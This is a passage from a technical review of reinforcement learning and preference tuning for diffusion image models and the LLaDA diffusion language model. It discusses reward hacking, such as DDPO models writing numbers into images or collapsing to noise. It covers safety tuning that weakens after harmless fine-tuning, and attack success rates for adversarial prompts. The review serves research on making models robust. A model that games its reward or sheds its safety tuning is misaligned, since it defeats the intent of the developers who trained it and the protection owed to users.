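The weight $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. Choi and colleagues tried three versions. The path-KL weight, $(1-t)/t$, comes from the standard derivation of the bound. It is 9 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.9$, so errors on nearly clean images dominate. The simple weight is 1 at every noise level. The adaptive weight is $t$ divided by the network's mean absolute error on that noisy image, which keeps a few badly predicted images from dominating an update.

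They combined these estimates with four losses: GRPO, exact policy gradient (EPG), proximal exact policy gradient (PEPG) and proximal advantage regression (PAR). EPG, the simplest, drops GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation. PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, and PAR fits the log of the probability ratio directly to the advantage. In theory, EPG, PEPG and PAR have the same optimum, which is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

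With PEPG, the ELBO and the deterministic sampler, the GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. Choi and colleagues report that this was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that also learns only from finished images, including poor ones.

The starting score of 0.24 makes the gain look larger than it is, because it was measured without classifier-free guidance, the usual practice of exaggerating the prompt's effect on each prediction. With guidance, the untuned model scores 0.63, so guidance alone accounts for over half of the rise. Choi and colleagues write that they used guidance when scoring the tuned models on GenEval, which would make 0.63 the proper baseline.

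The full comparison on GenEval includes two scores that the models were not trained on, a predicted aesthetic rating and ImageReward, a model of human preference:

| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | Aesthetic rating | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Path | Random | 0.92 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Path | Random, with guidance | 0.95 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | Random | 0.90 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
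| EPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 5.33 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Random | 0.96 | 5.47 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 5.33 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | Random | 0.94 | 5.26 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 5.42 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.94 | 5.10 | 1.03 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the ELBO is the main reason training is fast, stable and effective, and that the loss matters much less. The results support the claim about the loss well. With the ELBO and the deterministic sampler, training with each of the four losses ended between 0.94 and 0.96, and three repeated runs each of PEPG and PAR differed by about 0.01.

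The case for the ELBO is weaker. Only the first and third rows compare the two estimates with the same loss, the same sampler and no guidance, and the path-based estimate scores slightly higher on GenEval there. The ELBO run in that pair was also the only one in which the researchers had to limit gradient size to keep training stable. They tried the path-based estimate only with the loss used in these two rows.

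Much of the speed advantage comes from the sampler. Flow-GRPO needed 423 GPU hours to reach 0.95. The ELBO with the random sampler was 1.24 times as fast, taking about 340 hours. Switching to the deterministic sampler, which makes a usable image in 10 steps instead of the random sampler's 40, cut this to about 90 hours. The likelihood estimate is still partly responsible for the speedup, because only the ELBO permits the deterministic sampler.

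Using an ELBO does not guarantee good results either. Advantage weighted matching (AWM), an earlier method that combines GRPO with the simple weight and a deterministic sampler, scored 0.89 on GenEval when Choi and colleagues ran it without guidance. The released Flow-GRPO model, trained with the path-based estimate, scored 0.95.

In the 2023 experiment, reward-weighted training used an ELBO and did worse than DDPO. The new results cast doubt on the idea that the ELBO was the cause, because here it performs competitively once the loss also lowers the likelihood of poor images. The older method probably did worse because of how it used its rewards, although the base models also differ.

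### More accurate estimates brought no gain

Choi and colleagues also varied how they computed the ELBO, combining each of the three weights with two ways of averaging. One estimated the likelihood from a single noise level at a time, and the other pooled all levels in the schedule before computing the probability ratio. Four of the six versions trained stably and performed well. The exceptions were the two with the path-KL weight.

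The weight derived from the actual bound performed worst, and the successful versions used different weights. Pooling all noise levels gives a more accurate estimate but did not improve results. One reason is that the single-level version still visits every level during training, so much of the noise averages out over successive updates. The current and previous models are also evaluated on the same noisy image, so part of the error cancels in the ratio of their likelihood estimates. At least for image models, a useful training signal does not seem to require an accurate likelihood.

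The comparison provides little evidence about the depth of alignment. Choi and colleagues ran neither a fine-tuning test nor an image version of the prefill test. Their rewards concerned object counts, legible text and human taste, and none required the model to suppress anything.

The two estimates may differ in depth. By Young's argument, when the reward checks only the layout, path-based training should give almost no signal to the late steps that add texture. ELBO-based updates at those steps cancel on average only if the network is already the best possible denoiser of its own images, which is never quite true in practice. Training with the ELBO may therefore change late steps more, though not necessarily in ways that improve the reward. Flow-GRPO already computes the KL divergence at each denoising step for its penalty, so checking this would take little extra work.

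### Reward hacking and loss of diversity

A rising reward can also come from reward hacking, and DDPO produced early examples. When Black and colleagues rewarded images that compress badly, the model eventually produced nothing but noise. When they rewarded pictures with the right number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model, the tuned model learned to write something like the number into the picture, as in one image that showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

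Flow-GRPO's experiments measured how much the KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues trained on three rewards with and without it. They then rated images for a separate set of prompts with DeQA, an automatic judge of image quality, and with ImageReward:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
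| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval model scored just as high on its task, but image quality fell sharply. Training on PickScore left the quality scores intact, but the images lost diversity. They converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this but required longer training.

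Black and colleagues raised the possibility that such penalties do no more than stopping training early would. Flow-GRPO's results are evidence against this, since the penalized models reached almost the same rewards without the damage. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early also leaves the causes of hacking in place.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the reward. A reward model is accurate only for images like those it learned from, and a rule such as object detection checks only one property. At the optimum of the penalized objective with $\beta = 0.1$, an image that the reward model overrates by 0.2 is $\exp(0.2/0.1) \approx 7.4$ times as probable as it should be. Exact likelihoods would not help, because they would lead the model to the same faulty optimum. The objective can also reduce diversity, however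 accurate the likelihood estimate, because the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring images as $\beta$ approaches zero.

A stronger penalty also holds the model back where the reward is right, so He and colleagues apply it only to images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. They report that penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

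The clearest evidence that reward hacking does not depend on approximate likelihoods comes from Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token and so has exact likelihoods. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained it on four rewards: a human-preference score called HPS, an object detector, a model that judges whether the image fits the prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Training on HPS led to garish colours, and training on the detector led to simple scenes built around single objects. Under every reward, the model produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

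Existing reward models mostly fail to detect such errors. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one with visible artefacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic rating did so in only 42%. A new reward built from about 200 example images reached 80%. The larger Janus-Pro model had a realism score of 0.55 before tuning, 0.47 after training on HPS alone, and 0.66 after training on HPS and the new reward together. But HPS alone improved realism on the smaller model, so a hackable reward does not always make images worse overall.

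How a method computes its probability ratios can still affect how severe hacking is. *Flow-Factory* (2026), a software framework for training flow-matching models, includes GRPO-Guard, a variant of Flow-GRPO. When training uses random paths, the ratios that GRPO clips tend to fall below one. The upper clipping limit then seldom takes effect, and high-reward images can change the model too much. GRPO-Guard corrects this by reweighting the loss at each step, which reduces hacking. The step probabilities here are exact, so the problem comes from how the loss uses them.

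Choi and colleagues describe their result as free of reward hacking because scores other than the training reward held up. In the one matched pair, the ELBO run had a better aesthetic rating (5.03 against 4.55) but a slightly lower ImageReward. When AWM, which also relies on the ELBO, was trained on text rendering, its ImageReward ended at −0.13, compared with 0.85 for the untuned model with guidance. Several of these scores come from the same kinds of model that failed to detect artefacts in tests by Hong and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues did not measure diversity. *PAST* (2026), which adds rewards at intermediate denoising steps, still describes reward hacking as unresolved.

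### Why reward hacking is not shallow alignment

Reward hacking and shallow alignment can both look superficially like success, but they have different causes. A model that hacks its reward has learned the wrong behaviour, which a better judge can detect in its ordinary output. A shallowly aligned model such as Llama 2 behaves correctly on ordinary requests and fails only under attack or after further training.

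A developer might train an image model to avoid graphic violence, using a classifier as the reward. If the model learns to add a faint pattern that fools the classifier, it has hacked the reward, and a better classifier would help. If it draws peaceful scenes but still completes a violent one when the coarse layout is already in place, its alignment is shallow. A better classifier might not fix that, because even a perfect reward gives little signal about situations the model hardly ever reaches in training.

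Reward hacking can also change a model deeply. The DDPO model that ended up generating pure noise had moved very far from its base model. The KL penalty protects against hacking by keeping the tuned model close to the original, but that closeness may make the original behaviour easier to restore.

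## Safety-tuned image models after further training

Safety tuning teaches an image model to suppress unwanted content. When three studies fine-tuned safety-tuned models on harmless images, the models' safety often weakened within a few hundred training steps. However, almost all of these models had been safety-tuned with methods that don't use preference pairs.

### AlignGuard

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the Diffusion-DPO loss, which compares denoising errors on a preferred and a rejected image, to safety. The preference pairs were built from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. For each concept, a language model wrote prompts describing unsafe scenes, then rewrote each prompt to remove the unsafe element while changing as little else as possible. The image model generated an image from each version. This produced 23,690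 pairs without human labelling, and training used 15,690 of them.

Each pair enters the loss twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, and the safe image is preferred both times. The first term teaches the model to ignore part of an unsafe request, and the second keeps it following harmless instructions. Without the second term, 16% of images were unsafe after tuning, instead of 7%, and harmless images matched their prompts less well.

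Liu and colleagues kept the original weights frozen and trained seven low-rank adapters, one per category. These adapters are small matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. To merge the adapters, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through each one and noted which adapter responded most strongly at each neuron. The merged adapter takes each neuron from the adapter that most often had the strongest response there. It produced unsafe images for 4% to 9% of test prompts, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all categories at once.

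AlignGuard reduced the share of unsafe images on held-out prompts from the same dataset from 51% to 7% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 49% to 9% for SDXL. On two sets of human-written prompts, the share for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16%. With ESD, a method that erases concepts without preference pairs, the share was 22% on the held-out prompts. That comparison favours AlignGuard because ESD and the other baselines failed when given all 723 concepts to remove, so they received only the seven category names.

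The tuned model was also more robust to adversarial prompts, which an algorithm has altered to look harmless but still produce unsafe images. Across four methods of making these prompts, the untuned model gave unsafe images 43% to 67% of the time, ESD 21% to 43%, and AlignGuard 7% to 12%.

One experiment trained an image model to refuse by making a plain black image the preferred output, but the tuned model still produced unsafe images for 21% of prompts. The rate was 16% when the preferred output was the unsafe image with a warning sign over it, and 7% when it was the paired safe image. A model trained on the paired images tends to keep the pose and layout of the unsafe scene and change only the offending details. Since the early, noisy steps determine the layout, this kind of tuning probably acts mostly on later steps, whereas a language model's refusal is decided in the first few tokens.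 If so, the tuned model might do fairly well on a prefill test that starts from a half-noised unsafe image.

Some of these numbers are less stable than they look. The share of unsafe images did not fall steadily with more training data. It was 10%, 16% and 17% after training on 10%, 25% and 50% of the data, and 7% after training on the full set. The evidence that tuning did little damage is also thin, because it rests on two common scores, one for the images' overall realism and one for how well they match their prompts. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show that such scores can miss wrong colours, objects and counts. One erasure method they tested slightly improved the realism score but lowered the score on detailed questions about the images from 76.3 to 71.6.

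Liu and colleagues suggest that merging the adapter into the model's weights makes the safety tuning difficult to reverse. Merging does stop a user from deleting the adapter, but their main experiments do not test whether the safety tuning withstands further training.

### Erasing a concept without preference pairs

The fine-tuning studies mostly tested concept erasure, which changes a model so that prompts for a chosen concept no longer produce it. One common approach steers the network's noise predictions away from the concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a version of it with the target

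$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(y_t) - \lambda\,\big[\epsilon_0(y_t, c) - \epsilon_0(y_t)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_0(y_t)$ is the original network's prediction of the noise without a prompt, $\epsilon_0(y_t, c)$ is its prediction when the prompt names the concept $c$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the erasure. If the two predictions for one value are 0.30 and 0.50, and $\lambda = 1$, the target is 0.30 − (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10, so the concept's name now shifts the prediction down by 0.20 instead of up. Training minimizes the squared difference between the new network's prediction and this target.

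ESD works in a similar way. Other methods, such as UCE, calculate new attention weights from a formula. Neither approach needs to estimate an image's likelihood or compare a preferred image with a rejected one. So if models with erased concepts lose their safety easily, a poor likelihood estimate cannot be the reason.

### Safety loss from cartoon images

The first of the three studies dates from 2024. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with a more aggressive method called SDD. They then trained the models on three sets of cartoon-style images that they had checked for exposed bodies. Two sets showed characters from Pokémon and Naruto. The third came from Danbooru, a site for anime-style drawings, and was chosen to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The table gives the percentage of images with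 exposed body parts, using prompts that asked for or hinted at nudity:

| Safety method | Before further training | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, adapter | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, adapter detached during training | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
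| SDD, adapter | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, adapter detached during training | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The untuned model produced slightly less nudity after training on the cartoons (first row), so the cartoons did not teach it to produce nudity. The rate rose in the safety-tuned models because the suppression weakened.

The timing supports this. When Kim and colleagues generated images every 200 steps, nudity returned first and the cartoon style appeared later. They suggest that training initially moves the weights back towards the original model. With adapters, the final weights are

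$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{new}}$$

where $W_0$ are the original weights, $\Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the safety adapter and $\Delta W_{\mathrm{new}}$ comes from further training. If $\Delta W_{\mathrm{new}}$ partly cancels $\Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}}$, the model drifts back towards $W_0$.

Kim and colleagues used five photographs of sneakers to test whether further training can cancel safety tuning. They trained one new adapter with the safety adapter in place and another without it, then attached each to the original model. The model produced harmful images 62% of the time with the first adapter and 32% with the second. Training on sneakers had apparently made the first adapter counteract the safety tuning.

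Their remedy is therefore to detach the safety adapter, train the new one on the original model, and attach both for use. The rates in the table then stay low, though ESD's still rises somewhat on two of the three datasets. Like Qi and colleagues' protective loss for language models, the remedy works only if whoever does the further training cooperates. AlignGuard's merged adapter could be handled the same way if the developer keeps it separate from the model's weights.

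Kim and colleagues also trained FLUX.1, a newer model, on the Pokémon images. The share of generated images containing an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25% in 2,000 steps, although the training images had no signatures. The cause is harder to identify here because FLUX.1's developers had not disclosed how they aligned it, so it is unclear what they had done to suppress signatures.

### SPQR

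*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) turns the fine-tuning test into a benchmark that gives each method four scores. Safety is one minus the share of harmful images before further training. Prompt adherence measures how well images match harmless prompts, and quality measures how realistic they look. Robustness compares harm before and after training on harmless data. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so three high scores cannot make up for one very low one.

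The researchers applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained each resulting model in several ways. The full version updates the whole denoising network on about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs. The adapter version uses the same dataset but trains only low-rank adapters. A third version updates the whole network on photographs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, one language at a time.

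| Method | Safety before | Robustness, full training | Robustness, adapter | Robustness, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.259 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.477 | 0.960 | 0.464 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.684 | 0.571 | 0.363 |
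| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.726 | 0.942 | 0.502 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 |

A model's initial safety is a poor guide to its safety after further training. STEREO started out safer than RECE but did much worse after full training. Captions in other languages lowered robustness for most methods, especially ESD. A few methods were also tested on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, with similar results, so the problem is not limited to old models.

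The size of the losses is hard to judge from these scores. The formula for robustness is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the rise in harm. No change gives 0.5, so a perfectly stable method would get a mediocre score. Harm appears to be in percentage points, because with fractions the score could never reach 0.98. A rise of two points then gives 0.12 and a fall of four points gives 0.98. Read literally, Forget-Me-Not became less than two points worse and ESD slightly safer, which does not fit the collapse in safety that the paper describes. Alam and colleagues give no harm rates after training that could settle this. The automatic judges also disagreed with human raters on roughly one image in ten. The scores are therefore better for ranking methods than for estimating how many harmful images return.

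Alam and colleagues conclude that training with adapters usually removes less of a model's safety than full training. Six of the eleven methods scored higher with adapters, some by a wide margin, while four scored lower. But the adapter runs lasted one to three passes through the data and the full runs ten to twenty, so part of the advantage may come from shorter training. A cleaner comparison varied only the adapter's size, which limits how much of the model training can change. As the adapter's rank rose from 4 to 16, robustness fell from 0.981 to 0.867 for ESD and from 0.742 to 0.398 for SPM.

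Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that where the safety tuning is stored also matters. When ESD had changed all the weights, training an adapter on Pokémon images barely changed the rate of unsafe images, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When ESD was in an adapter, the rate rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. AlignGuard also stores its safety tuning in an adapter, which might make it fragile, although its loss is quite different from ESD's.

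Good results on adversarial prompts do not imply that a model will stay safe after further training. Yousaf and colleagues tested four of the same methods on nudity, mainly with adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn had the lowest average attack success rate (0.4%), followed by STEREO (2.5%), MACE (7.4%) and RECE (18.1%). In SPQR, the order is reversed for robustness to full training. Four methods are too few to establish a trade-off, and the two studies measured different kinds of harm. Still, AlignGuard's strong results against adversarial prompts are weak evidence of how it would perform in a fine-tuning test.

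### Training on four photographs of a dog

Li and colleagues provide recent rates before and after much lighter training. They erased guns and, separately, nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods. They then trained each model for 200 steps on four photographs of one dog, a typical way to personalize an image model. The table shows how often prompts for the erased concept succeeded, as percentages:

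| Erasure method | Guns before | Guns after | Nudity before | Nudity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 44 | 50 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 28 | 54 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 | 52 | 83 |
| SPM | 22 | 24 | 44 | 58 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 2 | 30 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Every rate rose, though some rises are too small to be informative. All the gun rates are multiples of two, which would fit a test with 50 prompts, where one image changes the rate by two points. The nudity rates are high partly because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. Even so, Co-Erasing suppressed nudity almost completely before further training on images of a dog alone, and failed on nearly a third of prompts afterward.

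ResAlign and SHACE lost the least. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases the concept. SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, restricts which weights the erasure may change. It first fine-tunes the original model on unrelated subjects to find attention heads (small units that combine information from the prompt and the image) whose output barely changes. It then freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, on the theory that later training tends to restore their original behaviour, which would undo any erasure stored in them.

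Freezing heads made a large difference. With the same erasure loss but no frozen heads, the success rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% after the dog training, compared with 6% for SHACE. The explanation based on stability has weaker support, because freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, also kept the rate low, at 4%. SHACE did better than these variants on one set of adversarial prompts, but it had already done so before the dog training.

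This experiment is useful for the question of likelihoods because it kept the loss the same and changed only which weights the erasure could use. That change lowered the rate after further training from 34% to 6% or less. Two models trained on the same signal can therefore look equally safe at first but differ greatly in how long that safety lasts.

These tests cover accidental loss of safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other methods that change a model's weights can guarantee protection against a user who trains directly on images of the erased concept.

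### Exact likelihoods, estimates and none at all

Language models show the same weakness. Ten steps of harmless training raised Llama 2's attack success rate to 22%. ESD's rate for guns reached a similar level after 200 steps on dog photographs. The step counts don't show which model is more fragile, because the models, batch sizes and learning rates differ. Llama 2 computes exact likelihoods and ESD's loss uses none, so safety tuning can be easy to undo even without any error in a likelihood estimate.

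Diffusion-DPO might still add a weakness of its own. Fu and colleagues found that it often makes the network worse at denoising both preferred and rejected images. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the network to denoise better, and because the network uses the same weights for all images, some of that improvement could spread to the images that safety tuning suppressed.

SPQR's results are compatible with such a repair effect. Image realism improved after full training for all eleven methods. The five methods with the smallest improvements had robustness scores between 0.657 and 0.980, while the other six scored between 0.149 and 0.726. Further training tended to restore more quality and more harmful content in models that erasure had damaged more. AlignGuard might therefore do well, since it hardly changed the realism score of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even if the repair effect is real, it comes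 from a loss that rewards higher errors on rejected images, so a more accurate likelihood estimate might not prevent it.

A direct test would tune copies of one image model on AlignGuard's pairs, some using a single random noise draw per pair and others averaging over many draws before applying the DPO loss. After this tuning, the copies would need to be equally safe and have the same weights changed, because both factors affect the outcome. If unsafe images then returned just as quickly in both groups after the same training on dog photographs, estimation noise would not be the cause. The test could not rule out the gap between the exact likelihood and its bound, because that gap would remain in both groups.

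## LLaDA 1.5: preference tuning with a noisy estimate

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tuned copies of LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, on the same preference pairs with different numbers of random draws, which isolates the effect of estimation noise. They measured how noisy the estimates were and how the tuned models scored on benchmarks, but not how deep the changes went.

LLaDA has 8 billion parameters. Its network resembles Llama's, except that every position can use information from every other. Its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and then on 4.5 million example answers. They did no preference tuning, so Zhu and colleagues added it and called the result LLaDA 1.5.

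Diffusion language models have since become larger and much faster. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3, released in October 2026, writes over 1,000 tokens per second and is on par with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic optimized for speed. Google's open DiffusionGemma reaches about 1,500 tokens per second, though the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges some loss of quality compared with the autoregressive Gemma 4 model it started from.

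### Four ELBOs in one score

The method behind LLaDA 1.5, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), keeps the DPO loss but replaces each log-likelihood with an estimated ELBO. With $\hat B$ for such an estimate, the preference score becomes

$$\hat s = \beta\Big[\big(\hat B_\theta(y_w) - \hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\hat B_\theta(y_l) - \hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each of the four terms is an average over two kinds of random choice, how many tokens to mask and which ones:

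$$\hat B(y) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{k=1}^{n_m} \ell(y, m_{jk})$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of masking levels, $n_m$ the number of masks drawn at each level, and $m_{jk}$ one such mask. The term $\ell$ is the estimate from a single mask, with the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens scaled up to the whole answer.

Over many draws, $\hat s$ averages to the score $s$ computed from the true ELBOs. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, *GDSD* (2026) calls the remaining difference between the ELBOs and the log-likelihoods non-negligible.

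### From an unbiased score to a biased loss

The DPO loss is a convex function of the score, so noise in $\hat s$ raises the average loss even though $\hat s$ itself is right on average. Zhu and colleagues prove two bounds on the damage:

$$|\text{bias of the loss}| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big], \qquad V_{\mathrm{est}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

The outer averages are over preference pairs, and $V_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the variance that estimation adds to a pair's loss. Exact DPO has no such term, though it shares the variance from training on a random batch of pairs. The proof uses the bound that the slope of $-\log\sigma$ is at most 1 in absolute value, so an error in the score changes the loss by at most the size of that error.

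These bounds are loose. The curvature of $-\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1/4, so the bias is at most an eighth of the score's variance. When the variance is 1, this limits the bias to 0.125, while the theorem's bound is 1, which is larger than the loss before tuning (0.69).

The gradient matters more than the loss, since it determines how the model changes. For one pair, the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\hat s)\,\nabla_\theta \hat s$. The factor $\sigma(-\hat s)$ is the pair's weight, and $\nabla_\theta \hat s$ is the direction in which the weights of the network move. Noise affects both. The corresponding theorem bounds the gradient's bias by

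$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C}{4}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_\theta \hat s)}\right]$$

where $C$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla_\theta \hat s$. The first term covers errors in the weight and the second covers errors in the direction. In fact the first term is enough. The estimated direction is correct on average, so its noise slows training but causes no bias unless it coincides with errors in the weight.

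Errors in the weight do not average out. Suppose the model has already learned a pair, with a true score of 2. The exact weight is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. If the score estimate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, the average weight rises to about 0.22, because underestimating the score raises the weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For a pair the model has not learned, with a true score of 0, the average weight remains 0.5. The unlearned pair therefore gets about twice the weight of the learned one, instead of about four times.

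Noise thus blurs the distinction between learned and unlearned pairs without weakening the push on learned ones. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, so the dataset contains the pair in both orders. Exact DPO settles at a score of 2, where the two orders balance. With the same noise, they balance a little above 3, so the tuned model ends up further from the reference model, as if the penalty for drift were smaller.

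### More draws, more masking levels, shared masks

VRPO reduces the variance of the score in three ways, none of which biases it. The most obvious is to draw more masks. Doubling the number of masks halves the variance of each ELBO estimate but doubles the training compute.

The other two remedies cost nothing. One is to use every draw for a new masking level. The variance of an estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B) = \frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_m}{n_t\,n_m}$$

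where $V_t$ is the variance between masking levels and $V_m$ the variance between masks at the same level. With $V_t = 6$ and $V_m = 2$, eight masks at a single level give a variance of 6.25, while one mask at each of eight levels gives 1. Repeating a level reduces only the part of the noise that comes from which tokens are hidden.

The last remedy is to score the same answer under the tuned and the reference model with the same masks. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling. A mask that happens to hide difficult tokens lowers both estimates, and most of the error disappears when one subtracts them. If all four estimates have variance $v$, and the two estimates for the same answer have correlation $\rho$, then

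$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = 4\beta^2 v\,(1-\rho)$$

With $v = 1$, independent masks give a variance of $4\beta^2$. If sharing masks produces a correlation of 0.9, the variance is $0.4\beta^2$, a tenth as large.

Sharing masks between the policy and the reference model makes the weight less noisy, but it doesn't directly reduce the noise in the direction. The reference model is frozen, so it drops out of $\nabla_\theta \hat s$ and its errors can't cancel the policy's. Only more draws and more masking levels make the direction less noisy.

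### Training and benchmark gains

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, with $\beta = 0.2$ and eight draws per ELBO. About 35% of the pairs concerned creative writing, 18% knowledge questions and 14% mathematics, and only a small part concerned safety. Training took about 405 hours on H100 GPUs and used less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training.

They also trained versions with fewer draws, and one with four draws in which the two models used different masks. The table compares them on grade-school math (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), following precise instructions (IFEval) and difficult user requests (Arena-Hard). The last two rows give the variance caused by estimation, using a single layer's gradient as a proxy for the full gradient.

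| | LLaDA before tuning | One draw | Four draws | Four draws, masks not shared | Eight draws (LLaDA 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 47.0 | 52.4 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Variance of the score | | 44.0 | 2.2 | 2,183.7 | 1.0 |
| Variance of the gradient | | 13.0 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

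LLaDA 1.5 gained 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on HumanEval, 4.0 on IFEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement may come from imitating the preferred answers rather than from learning from comparisons, because Zhu and colleagues replaced some of those answers with ones from stronger models and did not test how much LLaDA would have gained from imitation alone. The model also gained 3.6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, no score rose by more than 0.5 points, and one, MMLU-Pro, fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

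Comparing versions that used different numbers of draws avoids this problem, since they all used the same data. With one draw, the model achieved about a third of the full gain on GSM8K, two fifths on HumanEval and IFEval, and four fifths on Arena-Hard. Most of the benefit of extra draws came from the first few. Going from four to eight added 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on IFEval, so eliminating the remaining noise would probably add little. HumanEval is less informative because it has only 164 problems, and LLaDA 1.5's gain of 3.0 points is only five problems.

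Spreading the draws across levels also helped: using one mask at each of four levels, instead of four masks at a single level, reduced the score variance from 7.3 to 2.2 and raised GSM8K accuracy from 81.4% to 82.8%.

Without shared masks, the score variance was about a thousand times as large as with them, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.999 between the tuned and reference models' estimates when they share masks. The correlation is this high because the two models are still very similar, and it should fall as they diverge. With the extra noise, only the HumanEval score dropped clearly. GSM8K and IFEval scores fell by less than a point, and the Arena-Hard score rose.

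Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. This seems doubtful, because the tuned model trains on the same number of masks whether or not the reference model uses the same ones. Separate masks add variety only for the reference model, which is not trained.

A better explanation may be that errors in the weight do less harm than errors in the direction. Without shared masks, a pair's weight is close to random, but each update still raises the estimated ELBO of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. With a single draw, the direction is unreliable. The two versions had similar gradient variance (10.6 and 13.0), but the version with separate masks did better on three of the four tests.

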